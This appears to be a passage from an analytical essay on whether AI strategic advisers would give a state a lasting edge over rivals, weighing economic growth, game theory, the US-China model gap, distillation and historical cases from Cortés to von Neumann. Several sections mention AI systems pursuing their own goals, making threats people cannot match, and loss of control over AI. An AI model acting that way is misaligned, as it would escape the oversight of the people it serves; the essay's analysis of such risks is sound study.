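A simplified example shows why small differences matter. A state leads its rival by 10 percent. Each year, reinvestment adds 8 percent to the size of that lead and imitation removes 5 percent, so the lead grows by 3 percent a year and reaches about 21 percent after 25 years. If the two rates were reversed, the lead would fall below 5 percent over the same period.

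Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, because nobody knows the true rates. In some, the follower catches up, but in others the feedback passes a threshold and a modest lead grows into extreme dominance, which Sytsma defines as a hundredfold gap in income. Wide use of AI and reinvestment can be enough to cause this, even without an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

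The model assumes that AI works reliably and can replace human workers in every task, so its results depend on technology that does not yet exist. A version with imperfect replacement can still produce lasting dominance. Sytsma also finds that a follower gains far more by acting early than by acting forcefully later, especially when the gap comes from using AI and reinvesting the gains. An adviser would therefore be very valuable if it could recognise early that a rival's lead had become self-reinforcing.

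AI might also change which resources count. *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), criticises analysts who treat AI as something that makes a nation 10 percent faster and stronger. It compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which made an army's strength depend on factories, steel and oil, when it had previously depended mostly on how many men a ruler could put in the field.

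They expect AI to make access to computing power, data and AI specialists a new source of strength, along with organisations that can use them. Population would matter less, and defence planners might track autonomous systems and the supply of AI chips as they once counted young men. Good scientists and engineers would matter more, because AI would multiply what each can do.

Daniels and Chang also think that technology changes what states compete for. When farms and workshops barely improved from one century to the next, conquest was a main way to get richer. Industry gave states another way, and conquest became rarer. If AI makes investment at home far more profitable than taking any territory, decisions about which territory to fight over will matter less, and so will advice about them. But Daniels and Chang foresee states using AI to sway foreign populations and disrupt foreign markets,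 which would still require a lot of strategic advice.

### Turning output into influence

A larger economy does not by itself persuade an ally or win a war. Similarly, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that a state that built AGI (AI that matches people at most cognitive work) would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes fail.

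CNAS describes five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China. The first is economic growth and productive capacity. The others are control over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control over AI, and political effects. Strategic advice is not on the list, although better decisions could affect all five. Its omission may reflect how analysts usually think about national power more than any finding that advice matters little.

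The richer side has lost many wars. Russia had a much larger economy than Japan in 1904 but lost the war that began that year. The United States left Afghanistan to the Taliban after twenty years there. *Deficiency of Disparity*, a study of how well broad measures of national power predict the outcomes of particular wars, examines both wars and the war in Ukraine. It attributes the outcomes to readiness, military doctrine, political constraints, and how much force each side could bring to the battlefield.

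These defeats weaken the case for output less than they seem to, because the loser usually had most of its resources elsewhere or did not care enough to use them. The United States lost in Vietnam but outlasted the Soviet Union, and Harrison's figures suggest why. By the late 1980s, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan had reached 70 to 80 percent of American income per head, while Soviet income was far behind and had been losing ground since 1973. Soviet leaders could turn an unusually large share of output into weapons, but not indefinitely.

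Cases where people misjudged a country's power can also fit the theory that economic output matters most. The Bulwark's *Why War Still Surprises* discusses the historian Phillips O'Brien, who doubts that anyone can predict a war by adding up power. One of O'Brien's examples is Russia, which many people called a great power in 2022 despite its weak economy and corrupt politics. Observers who had paid more attention to output might have been less surprised by how Russia's invasion of Ukraine went.

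The larger a state's economic lead, the more output it can waste without falling behind. With 1.28 times its rival's output, it can waste 22 percent and still match a rival that wastes nothing. With 6.6 times the output, it can waste almost 85 percent, so it would rarely need brilliant advice.

Nuclear weapons limit what even that state could do. Harrison thinks output may have mattered more between 1914 and 1945 than at any time before or since, because a large or rich country can now buy devastating force for a few billion dollars. A poor nuclear power can't outproduce a rich one, but it can make invasion too dangerous. The richer state would then have to use its wealth through trade, technology and aid instead, and choose well among them.

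Growth also depends on strategic choices. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, recommends that the United States avoid most military commitments abroad and concentrate on the economic foundations of its power: data, computing, energy and supply chains. An AI adviser that persuaded a government to do this would be arguing for the importance of economic output, and much of the later growth would result from its advice.

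Harrison's own ratios provide the strongest objection to leaving strategy out. Using 1938 figures for both years, the main Allied powers' output rose from 0.7 times that of the Axis in 1938 to 2.1 times in 1942. None of that change came from growth. France had dropped out, the Soviet Union had joined after Germany invaded it, and the United States had joined after Japan attacked it. A state that grew one percentage point a year faster than its rival would need about 113 years to triple its relative output. If it grew at 10 percent a year and its rival at 2 percent, it would need less than 15 years.

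## The case that neither side would gain a lasting edge from better advice

The cases for advice and for output both compare a state that has AI help with a rival that has none. A real rival would try to outguess the adviser, and would probably soon have one of its own. Even without one, a rival that hides its plans well limits how much any adviser can gain, however intelligent. Once both sides have equally good advisers, the difference in skill disappears and only the difference in resources remains.

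### Genius against a thinking opponent

The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring real military advantages, but smaller ones than people tend to imagine. One of his reasons comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In war, each side quickly learns to avoid being predictable, so it adopts a mixed strategy, choosing among its options at random with odds the enemy can't exploit. Even a perfect intelligence loses to such an opponent a good part of the time.

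His main example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Allies expected the main attack in the Low Countries and sent large forces there, but the decisive German attack came through the Ardennes, a hilly forest further south. Weisiger points out that if the French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and sent those forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. An AGI might have found the best plan available to Germany, but that plan would still have been a gamble.

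A simple game modelled on the German invasion of France in 1940 shows what limits the advantage from better advice. An attacker chooses one of two routes, and the defender can guard only one. An unopposed attack is worth 1 to the attacker through the Ardennes and 0.6 through the Low Countries. An attack that meets the defender's main force is worth nothing.

| | Defender guards the Ardennes | Defender guards the Low Countries |
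|---|---|---|
| Attack through the Ardennes | 0 | 1 |
| Attack through the Low Countries | 0.6 | 0 |

Let *q* be the chance that the defender guards the Ardennes. An attack there is worth 1 − *q* on average, and an attack through the Low Countries is worth 0.6*q*. The attacker will choose the route with the higher value, so the defender does best by making the two equal. They are equal when *q* is 0.625, and each route is then worth 0.375. The attacker can guarantee itself the same 0.375 by choosing the Ardennes 37.5 percent of the time and the Low Countries otherwise.

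No adviser can get the attacker more than 0.375 against this defender. If the French commander decides by rolling dice on the morning of the attack, there is no plan for an adviser to deduce. The defender doesn't need a brilliant adviser either, only a fair estimate of each route's value and a way to choose at random.

The result changes if the defender is predictable, because skill helps in this game only against a predictable opponent. If the defender always guards the Low Countries, the attacker goes through the Ardennes and gets 1. If the defender guards the Ardennes three times in ten, the attacker gets an average of 0.7 by taking that route.

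A defender can become predictable by misjudging the terrain. Suppose it thinks tanks can barely cross the Ardennes and values an attack there at 0.1 instead of 1. Even if it calculates its odds correctly from that number, it will guard the forest only one time in seven, and an attacker who knows the true value will get 0.86 on average. An adviser that only corrected its own side's beliefs about terrain would therefore be very valuable, even if it did nothing to outwit the opponent.

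The game also overstates the attacker's prospects by assigning no loss to a failed attack. If a failed attack through the Ardennes led to the army's encirclement, and that loss were half as large as the gain from a successful attack, best play would give the attacker only about 0.29.

Weisiger's other arguments are less speculative. Modern armies spread out, hide, and give up territory to gain time, because firepower destroys any force that gathers in one place. Even a superb planner could not break through such a defence without heavy losses. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and netting, so no weapon has kept its advantage for long. Weisiger also expects an early military AGI to have blind spots that a determined enemy would look for, since current models can solve hard problems and then fail at simple ones.

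He thinks AGI would be most likely to outperform people at cyberattack, but even there it has no reliable way into computers that defenders keep disconnected from outside networks. Nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on a nuclear power's core interests, since a single missile that got through could do intolerable damage.

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, goes further in *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000) and asks whether strategy works at all. He defines strategy as a plan for using military means to achieve political ends, and answers ten criticisms of the idea that anyone can do this. He thinks strategy is possible, but that any particular strategy has a weak chance of success at best.

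Some of the criticisms would apply less to a government with a good AI adviser. Leaders deceive themselves about their motives and struggle to compare complicated options, and an adviser could help with both. It could help less with luck. Britain's decision to fight on alone in 1940 looks wise partly because Hitler invaded the Soviet Union a year later, and historians can't rerun the war to see how often the decision would have succeeded. An adviser also can't stop a parliament or a quarrelling cabinet from trimming a coherent plan until it no longer works.

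### How predictable governments are

An obvious objection is that governments don't choose their strategies at random. They publish budgets, debate them in public and build fixed fortifications. They also want their rivals to predict some of what they will do. A promise to defend an ally deters an attack only if the rival believes it, so a state that randomized its response would lose much of the promise's benefit.

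Secrecy also matters less over decades than on the eve of a battle. A general can switch an attack from one road to another overnight, but a navy that decides to build aircraft carriers reveals its plans over ten years. Mixed strategies suit the choice between attacking through the Ardennes or the Low Countries much better than the choice of an ally or an industrial policy. An adviser that studied a rival's routines might therefore find plenty to exploit.

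But the rival's own adviser could point out the same routines. In the game, a French government that learned how predictable it was could switch to the right odds and cut the attacker's gain from 1 to 0.375. The attacker's extra gain lasts only until the defender gets good advice and acts on it.

Much of what governments waste comes from their own mistakes rather than from being outguessed by a rival. European officials haggled over vaccine prices, and Holtzendorff's experts misjudged British farming, without any enemy tricking them into it. Weisiger's argument implies a limit on what a state can gain by outwitting a rival, but it hardly applies to what a state can gain by avoiding its own blunders. However, two rivals can both avoid such blunders, in which case each gets more of what it wants without pulling ahead of the other.

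### When both sides have good advisers

Game theory has a precise version of the idea that skill cancels out, called a strategy-stealing argument, which AI researchers have borrowed. In some board games, an extra move can never hurt. Suppose the second player in such a game had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy as if playing second. Both players would then be sure to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

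In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applied the idea to a world in which some AI systems pursue goals of their own. Suppose such systems control 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. If people split into 99 groups with 1 percent each, and each group can pursue influence as effectively as the AI systems do, then by symmetry people should end up with about 99 percent of the influence over the future. The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever plan the AI systems use, a group of people with similar resources can use a matching one. People's influence also has to be flexible, because they haven't yet decided what they want in the long run.

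Applied to states, the assumption implies that a power with 40 percent of the resources and an adviser as good as anyone's should end up with roughly 40 percent of the influence. If both sides have equally good advisers, advice gives neither an edge, and the side with greater output should stay ahead.

Even if neither state gains an edge when both have advisers, each would still need one to keep up. If two states have 100 units of resources each and an adviser raises effectiveness from 0.5 to 0.8, they achieve 50 each without advisers and 80 each with them. If only one has an adviser, it achieves 80 and the other 50, so a state that gave up its adviser while its rival kept one would fall 30 units behind.

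Christiano lists several ways the assumption could fail, and most have a parallel in competition between states. The most important is that people may be unable to make capable AI systems work for them faithfully. AI systems with their own goals would then benefit from better thinking that nobody could copy. A government that can't trust its adviser would be at a similar disadvantage against one that can.

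The argument is also weak on threats. People need food, air and a habitable planet, and an AI system may not, so it can make threats that people can't match. States can also differ in what they are willing to risk. Suppose two nuclear powers with the same weapons and identical advisers both want a port. A state that presses its claim has a 90 percent chance of getting the port and a 10 percent chance of a war in which it would lose 100. If the port is worth 5 to one state, the expected value of pressing is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100, or −5.5, so its adviser recommends giving way. If the port is worth 20 to the other, the expected value is +8, so its adviser recommends pressing, and that state gets the port unless there is a war.

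The argument also depends on everyone caring equally about the long run. Christiano accepts that people who care less about it will lose some influence to those who care more. A democracy that spends on pensions while its rival spends on missiles would lose influence this way, and may be content to do so.

One reader of Christiano's post objected that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied, in essence, that people could use AI to help judge plans as well as make them. A cabinet would have to trust the AI a good deal to approve an alliance on that basis.

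Geography and timing add problems that Christiano's symmetrical groups don't have. Germany could not copy a strategy that depended on Britain being an island. If two powers each need the same neutral country on their side, the one that gets this advice first may sign the treaty, and the other can't sign it later. So it matters how long any lead in AI lasts, as well as whether there is one.

### How far behind China's models are

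No public test compares the advice that American and Chinese leaders receive, so the nearest evidence is the gap between the two countries' general AI models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs its own tests, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a leading Chinese model. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports results from Britain's AI Security Institute. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collects newer estimates from late November 2026.

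| Period or model | Source | How far Chinese models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Most of 2025 | UK institute, in NDTV | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4, spring 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | about 6 months |
| Summer 2026 | UK institute, in NDTV | 4 to 7 months |
| Late November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | 3 to 6 months, perhaps growing to 9 |

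The British and November figures are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are mostly Chinese.

Test scores can make the gap look much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence in which DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench tests, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's.

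Part of the disagreement comes from tests that have become so easy that the best models score about the same. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 answered 91.4 percent of graduate-level science questions correctly, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview answered 92.9 percent. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview 80.1. Hacking tests show a similar gap. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that a newer Chinese model scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

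Rankings also change within weeks. Kimi K3 was third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, the best American model scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model scored 47, although the index's methods had changed by then.

A seven-month lead in AI advisers would usually give a state little advantage. Suppose better models steadily raise a state's effectiveness from 0.5 to 0.8 over ten years, and its rival follows the same path seven months later. At any moment, the leader is then about 2 to 4 percent more effective than its rival. That edge is similar in size to the 3 percent lead in the earlier comparison of growth rates, which a state built up in three years by growing one percentage point faster than its rival.

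That average assumes steady progress. If a single new model raised effectiveness from 0.5 to 0.65, the leader would have a 30 percent edge until the rival caught up. Some decisions can't wait seven months. For example, less than three months passed between the German decision at Pless and the American declaration of war.

### Copying a model from its outputs

One reason the gap stays small is distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another. They send the stronger model, the "teacher", many questions and record its answers, along with its reasoning if they can see it. They train a weaker "student" model to give the same answers. They don't need access to the teacher's internal workings, so the method also works on models that a company keeps on its own servers.

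Distillation can be very cheap. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent about 600 dollars training one of Meta's Llama models to follow instructions, using answers from a stronger OpenAI model. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum 2026) compares this with 82,000 dollars for training Llama itself. But the researchers needed Llama to start with, and a state that wants to distil a frontier model still needs chips, engineers and a good model of its own.

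The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in this way. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it. American companies have responded by hiding more of their models' reasoning and watching for suspicious use. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap might grow to nine months because of these defences and tighter rules on renting American chips in Asia.

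Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may also produce a model with uneven abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at other tasks. A distilled model learns best what its developers asked the original model about. Few of those questions are likely to concern strategic choices, such as whether to abandon an ally, so a distilled model might write excellent software and still give mediocre strategic advice.

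A government could protect its AI adviser better than a company protects a public chatbot. Elbaum recommends that the Pentagon get temporary exclusive access to breakthrough capabilities before companies release them, then adapt the models with its own data. Rivals couldn't query the adapted version, but they could still copy the public model it was built on. The leading state might also spread the technology itself by offering its allies access as a reward.

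Copying could remove the leader's advantage and might also make its government more predictable. A rival with a close imitation of an American adviser could describe a crisis to it and get some idea of the advice Washington was about to receive. It could repeat this thousands of times to find the blind spots Weisiger worries about. To remain unpredictable, the government would have to keep its private information out of reach and sometimes reject the obvious recommendation.

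### When AI improves AI

This argument assumes that the rival stays close enough to catch up. Amodei warns that it may not, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic, and in January 2026 he thought that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation without human help.

A December 2025 model of AI geopolitics assumes that superpowers don't cooperate on limiting dangerous AI, and that access to the best AI outweighs every other factor in their rivalry. In the model, once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, until it has a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. Alternatively, people could lose control of the AI, or a state that saw itself falling behind could attack the leader's AI programme and start a war between superpowers. If AI progress levels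 off before AI can do the research, the future becomes much harder to predict.

The same lead in time can matter more when AI progress is faster. Suppose AI capability, on some scale, doubles every year. A rival seven months behind then has about two-thirds of the leader's capability. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every three months, a rival seven months behind has about a fifth. If it doubles every month, the rival has less than 1 percent.

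Measurements so far show no runaway lead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, from May 2026, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their models are speeding up their own research. So both countries have this feedback, and a follower with enough chips might keep pace. In the same month, CAISI found the gap widening, while an independent index showed it roughly steady. People expected the gap to widen by November, mostly because of American restrictions, which work whether or not AI improves itself. But a gap measured in months could stay the same well into an acceleration, so a stable lag is weak evidence that the leader won't pull away.

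Even a state with a runaway lead in AI would gain only a limited amount from better advice. An adviser a hundred times more capable than its rival can't raise a state's effectiveness above 1, and it can't get more than 0.375 from a defender who plays the 1940 game correctly. But it could design weapons and run factories the other side couldn't match. If the feedback takes hold, most of the leader's advantage would probably come from this growth in its resources.

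The trailing state would still have to decide whether to strike before the gap grew too wide, and its leaders' beliefs about the gap could matter as much as its real size. Weisiger thinks leaders who understand how little a first mover gains in war will see little reason for a preventive attack. Leaders who accept the December 2025 model would see a strong reason to attack.

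## What the historical analogies show

No government has yet relied on an AI adviser much better than its human ones during a long contest, so people who disagree about the value of such an adviser argue from history. Kokotajlo points to the conquistadors. Amodei named his imagined adviser after Bismarck. Others compare a lead in AI to the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs. In each case, a few people seem to have had, or could have had, influence far out of proportion to their resources.

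### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, and defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. Then the city's people rose against him and he lost much of his army. He recovered in Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. When Tenochtitlan fell in 1521, the attackers included about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, according to figures Kokotajlo took from Wikipedia.

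Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he met the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Atahualpa had just beaten his brother in a civil war fought during an epidemic. Pizarro promised peace, ambushed the emperor's attendants and took him prisoner, then ruled through him and later through puppet rulers. The Spaniards needed another forty years to end Inca resistance.

Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and wanted only the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515, sometimes from opponents who had more cannons.

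Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' diplomatic advantage came from experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for generations. If he is right, the case for AI advisers is stronger, because a model can learn from records of thousands of negotiations, while a minister lives through a few dozen. But this kind of advantage can fade. Within four years of Atahualpa's capture, the puppet emperor Manco Inca had rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements.

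Many historians now give native allies much more of the credit for the fall of Tenochtitlan. The archaeologist David Carballo, in a post for Oxford University Press (2021), describes the final assault on the city as the work of a joint Spanish and Mesoamerican army. Like the historian Matthew Restall, he considers it a myth that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire through weapons, tactics and courage. Tens of thousands of Mesoamericans fought alongside the Spaniards or served as guides and translators.

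According to SuperSummary's guide to Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because they expected to bring down the Aztecs together, and Cortés later claimed that he had devised the alliance. Tlaxcala used dangerous newcomers to destroy a stronger neighbour, then found that it couldn't control them.

Cortés also began badly with the Tlaxcalans, the allies he would need most. In HistoryNet's account, they sent out a small party to test his intentions. He attacked it, and a hidden army of about 3,000 then ambushed his men. He did better after the retreat from Tenochtitlan, when he had to hold a coalition together despite his army's defeat, so the case for his skill is stronger for 1520 than for 1519.

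The surviving documents make it hard to divide credit for the conquest between the Spaniards and their native allies. Conquistadors petitioned the Spanish crown for rewards, and as *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* explains, they deliberately understated the native forces. The Tlaxcalans claimed in their own petition that they had saved Cortés during the siege.

Steel and horses are a second rival explanation. HistoryNet describes Spanish arms as superior in nearly every category, with iron and steel against wood and stone. Restall and the historian Ross Hassig, both quoted in *Conquest of the Aztec Empire*, think better weapons were not enough to conquer anyone. Restall thinks the weapons kept the Spaniards alive until Spanish and native reinforcements came. That would fit Kokotajlo's argument, since somebody still had to win over the native reinforcements.

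Disease is a harder objection for Kokotajlo to answer. Smallpox swept through central Mexico before the final siege and killed people on every side, including the Aztec emperor who had driven Cortés out. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. He also points out that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. But the political scientist Jason Sharman has argued that disease mattered more than military superiority in the Americas, according to StrategyPage's review of his book. In Asia and Africa, where local people had no such vulnerability to disease, Europeans mostly got small coastal footholds.

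Albuquerque's case is therefore the cleanest, but also the most modest. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) describe the artillery fortress as the one European asset that worked everywhere, because it let the newcomers hold what they had taken. Sharman, in *Myths of military revolution*, stresses that Europeans found local allies and, above all, deferred to the powerful states around them. Deference was a good strategy for a small power, but it is very different from conquest. Kokotajlo also writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but in that year Albuquerque attacked Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed. The Portuguese never closed that route to other traders.

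### Bismarck's wars and alliances

Otto von Bismarck became Prussia's minister-president in 1862. Under him, Prussia fought Denmark alongside Austria in 1864, then fought Austria alongside Italy in 1866. After the Prussian victory at Königgrätz, King Wilhelm and his generals wanted to march on Vienna and take Austrian land. Bismarck talked them out of it because he expected to need Austria later. In 1870 he edited a telegram about a diplomatic quarrel so that it would insult the French, and France declared war. The south German states joined Prussia, the other powers stayed out, and Wilhelm became German emperor in January 1871.

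Bismarck spent the next nineteen years keeping France without allies. He signed an alliance with Austria-Hungary in 1879, added Italy in 1882, and made a secret Reinsurance Treaty with Russia in 1887. Germany and Russia each promised to stay neutral if the other went to war, unless Germany attacked France or Russia attacked Austria. The new emperor, Wilhelm II, forced Bismarck out in March 1890. Bismarck's successors declined to renew the Russian treaty that year, and by 1894 Russia and France were allies. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907.

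This story appeals to people who believe advice matters, because Germany did well and then badly, and the obvious change was who ran its foreign policy. Germany was also getting richer throughout. The table gives Paul Bairoch's estimates of each country's share of world manufacturing, which Kennedy used in his history of the great powers.

| Share of world manufacturing (percent) | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
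|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (all German states in 1860) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| France | 7.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Russia | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Austria-Hungary | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Britain | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |

In 1880, Germany and Austria-Hungary together had 1.65 times the manufacturing of France, the only great power set against them. By 1913 they had 3.1 times as much as France, but they also faced Russia and Britain, and had 0.7 times the manufacturing of the three combined. Germany's growth had nearly doubled its side's advantage over France, and the change in alignment more than cancelled this gain.

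That is good evidence that diplomatic alignment matters as much as decades of growth, but weaker evidence about Bismarck, because Germany's growth may have caused some of the realignment. Britain could ignore a Germany with 8 percent of world manufacturing more easily than one that had overtaken it and was building a battle fleet. But Germany chose to build the fleet, and an adviser could have argued against it.

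The wars of unification are also harder to credit to one man. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that the German Empire was built "more truly on coal and iron than on blood and iron". Prussia's customs union had tied most of the German states to its economy since 1834. In 1866 the Prussian infantry had breech-loading rifles, which the Austrians lacked. In 1870 Helmuth von Moltke's general staff used the railways to bring about 460,000 men to the French frontier in eighteen days, roughly twice as many as France had there.

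Prussia had no such advantage over France in total output. In 1860 the German states together had only about three-fifths of France's manufacturing output, and even in 1870 the two were probably close. So superior resources alone can't explain the victory. Organisation explains a good deal of it, and much of that was the work of Moltke and the army minister. Bismarck contributed by making sure that Prussia fought one great power at a time and stopped when it had what it wanted.

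A permanent adviser probably would not have kept Bismarck's alliances going after 1890. He lived until 1898, attacked his successors' policy in the newspapers, and in 1896 publicly revealed the lapsed Russian treaty. The government knew what he would have recommended and did something else. An AI adviser would also have needed Wilhelm II to listen, and Wilhelm had dismissed Bismarck partly because he wanted to rule for himself.

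Bismarck had also weakened the system before he left office. He accepted the annexation of Alsace-Lorraine from France in 1871, which gave every French government a reason to look for allies against Germany. In 1887, months after signing the Reinsurance Treaty, he stopped Germany's central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security for loans, and Russia turned to Paris for money. A patient adviser might have avoided that mistake and renewed the treaty, which would have kept the system going for some years. The adviser would still have had to reconcile Germany's promises to Austria and Russia, which both wanted influence in the Balkans.

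### Containment and preventive war

In February 1946, George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington a long telegram on Soviet behaviour. In an anonymous article in *Foreign Affairs* the next year, he argued that the United States should contain Soviet expansion patiently, without a war, until internal strains led to "either the break-up or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". The Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

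Kennan's advice is close to what a strategic adviser in the full sense would give. He told leaders which threats to take seriously and which to leave alone. In his view, only five regions had the industry to wage modern war: the United States, Britain, the Rhineland with its neighbouring industrial areas, Japan and the Soviet Union. Moscow held one, so the task was to keep it from getting another. This advice cost almost nothing to produce, and it directed billions of dollars in Marshall Plan aid to places where the money mattered.

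Still, the example is weaker evidence than it seems. Kennan wrote of containing the Soviet Union for ten to fifteen years, but it took more than forty. From 1950 the US government followed a much more military version of containment, set out in a policy paper called NSC-68, and Kennan spent decades objecting to it. He opposed the hydrogen bomb and the war in Vietnam. Nobody knows how well his own version would have worked. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, the United States also had nearly three times the Soviet Union's economic output in 1950, so even a fairly poor strategy might have succeeded.

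The mathematician John von Neumann gave very different advice. He had helped found game theory, advised the armed forces on nuclear weapons, and was widely considered one of the most intelligent men alive. He thought nuclear war with the Soviet Union was a matter of time, and favoured attacking first. *Life* magazine's obituary quotes him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

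Von Neumann's reasoning for preventive war was coherent. Suppose a preventive war would have killed 20 million people, and a later war with hydrogen bombs would have killed 400 million. Counting only deaths, the preventive war is better if it eliminates a risk of later war above 5 percent, or halves a risk above 10 percent. Von Neumann put the risk of a later war near 100 percent.

The case for preventive war therefore depended on how likely a later war was and whether an attack would work, and mathematics couldn't settle either question. Military planners doubted that an attack would work. The Harmon committee, a group of officers who reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in May 1949, estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop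 its army from advancing into Western Europe. Most people also reject killing millions of a country's people over a war its government has not started, however likely that war is. NSC-68 rejected preventive war too.

The absence of nuclear war during the Cold War does not prove von Neumann wrong. If the chance of nuclear war was 30 percent, peace was still the likelier result, and 30 percent is far above the threshold in the calculation. The better objection to his advice is that he was much too certain and left out considerations most people think decisive. An AI adviser could make the same mistakes while reasoning flawlessly from its premises, and its reputation for intelligence would make it harder to overrule.

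In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) compares the American lead in AI to the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He finds American restraint in those years striking, and worries that China's leaders may not count on it again and may act before the American lead can hurt them. He also disputes the claim that AI advisers would make war less bloody. He thinks commanders with AI might sacrifice their own soldiers more readily, as chess programs give up pieces more ruthlessly than grandmasters do.

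Ferguson calls the nuclear comparison imperfect. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, while Anthropic expected others to match its Mythos model within six to eighteen months. But a short lead in AI may be more usable than the longer lead in bombs was. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948 because it had to make each core from scarce material, whereas a developer can run many copies of an AI model as soon as training ends.

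*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison usually object that AI is software with many civilian uses, and that private companies build it. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful where the two technologies differ. Researchers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, warn against plans that failed, and make bold proposals thinkable. On that view, von Neumann's example is a fair warning about brilliant advisers, even though we can't infer from it how often they go wrong.

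### How striking cases mislead

People remember the conquistadors, Bismarck and Kennan because their results were extraordinary, which biases any lesson about skill drawn from them. As a hypothetical example, suppose we could rate the leaders' judgement in 100 contests between a weaker and a stronger power without knowing who won.

| | Weaker side won | Weaker side lost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker side had the better strategists | 8 | 32 |
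| It did not | 6 | 54 |

In the full table, better strategists raised the weaker side's chance of winning from 10 to 20 percent, so it still lost four times out of five. Someone who studies only the 14 upsets will find superior strategists in 8 of them and may conclude that skill beats resources. In practice the bias would be worse, because historians know who won and tend to see skill in winners.

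Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases for their success. He points out that Mexico and Peru were the two biggest empires in the Americas and says that the conquistadors did not have many failed attempts, but they had several. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, led a few hundred men into Florida in 1528, and four of them reached Mexico alive. Hernando de Soto, who had grown rich in Peru with Pizarro, landed in Florida with about 600 men in 1539. He died on the expedition, which lost about half its men and conquered nothing. De Soto had the steel, horses and experience that Kokotajlo thinks made the difference, but he found no single empire to capture and no rich capital to hold.

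Military history has a similar bias. In *Do Generals Matter?*, Nolan (2019) argues that historians favour bold commanders and spectacular battles over the dull work of wearing an enemy down. Hannibal won at Cannae and Napoleon at Austerlitz, but both lost their wars. A statistical ranking reported in InsideHook's *The Greatest Tactical General in History by the Numbers* places Napoleon far ahead of every other general, with 38 victories in 43 battles. The ranking was a hobby project, but it illustrates Nolan's point because the general it places first died a British prisoner.

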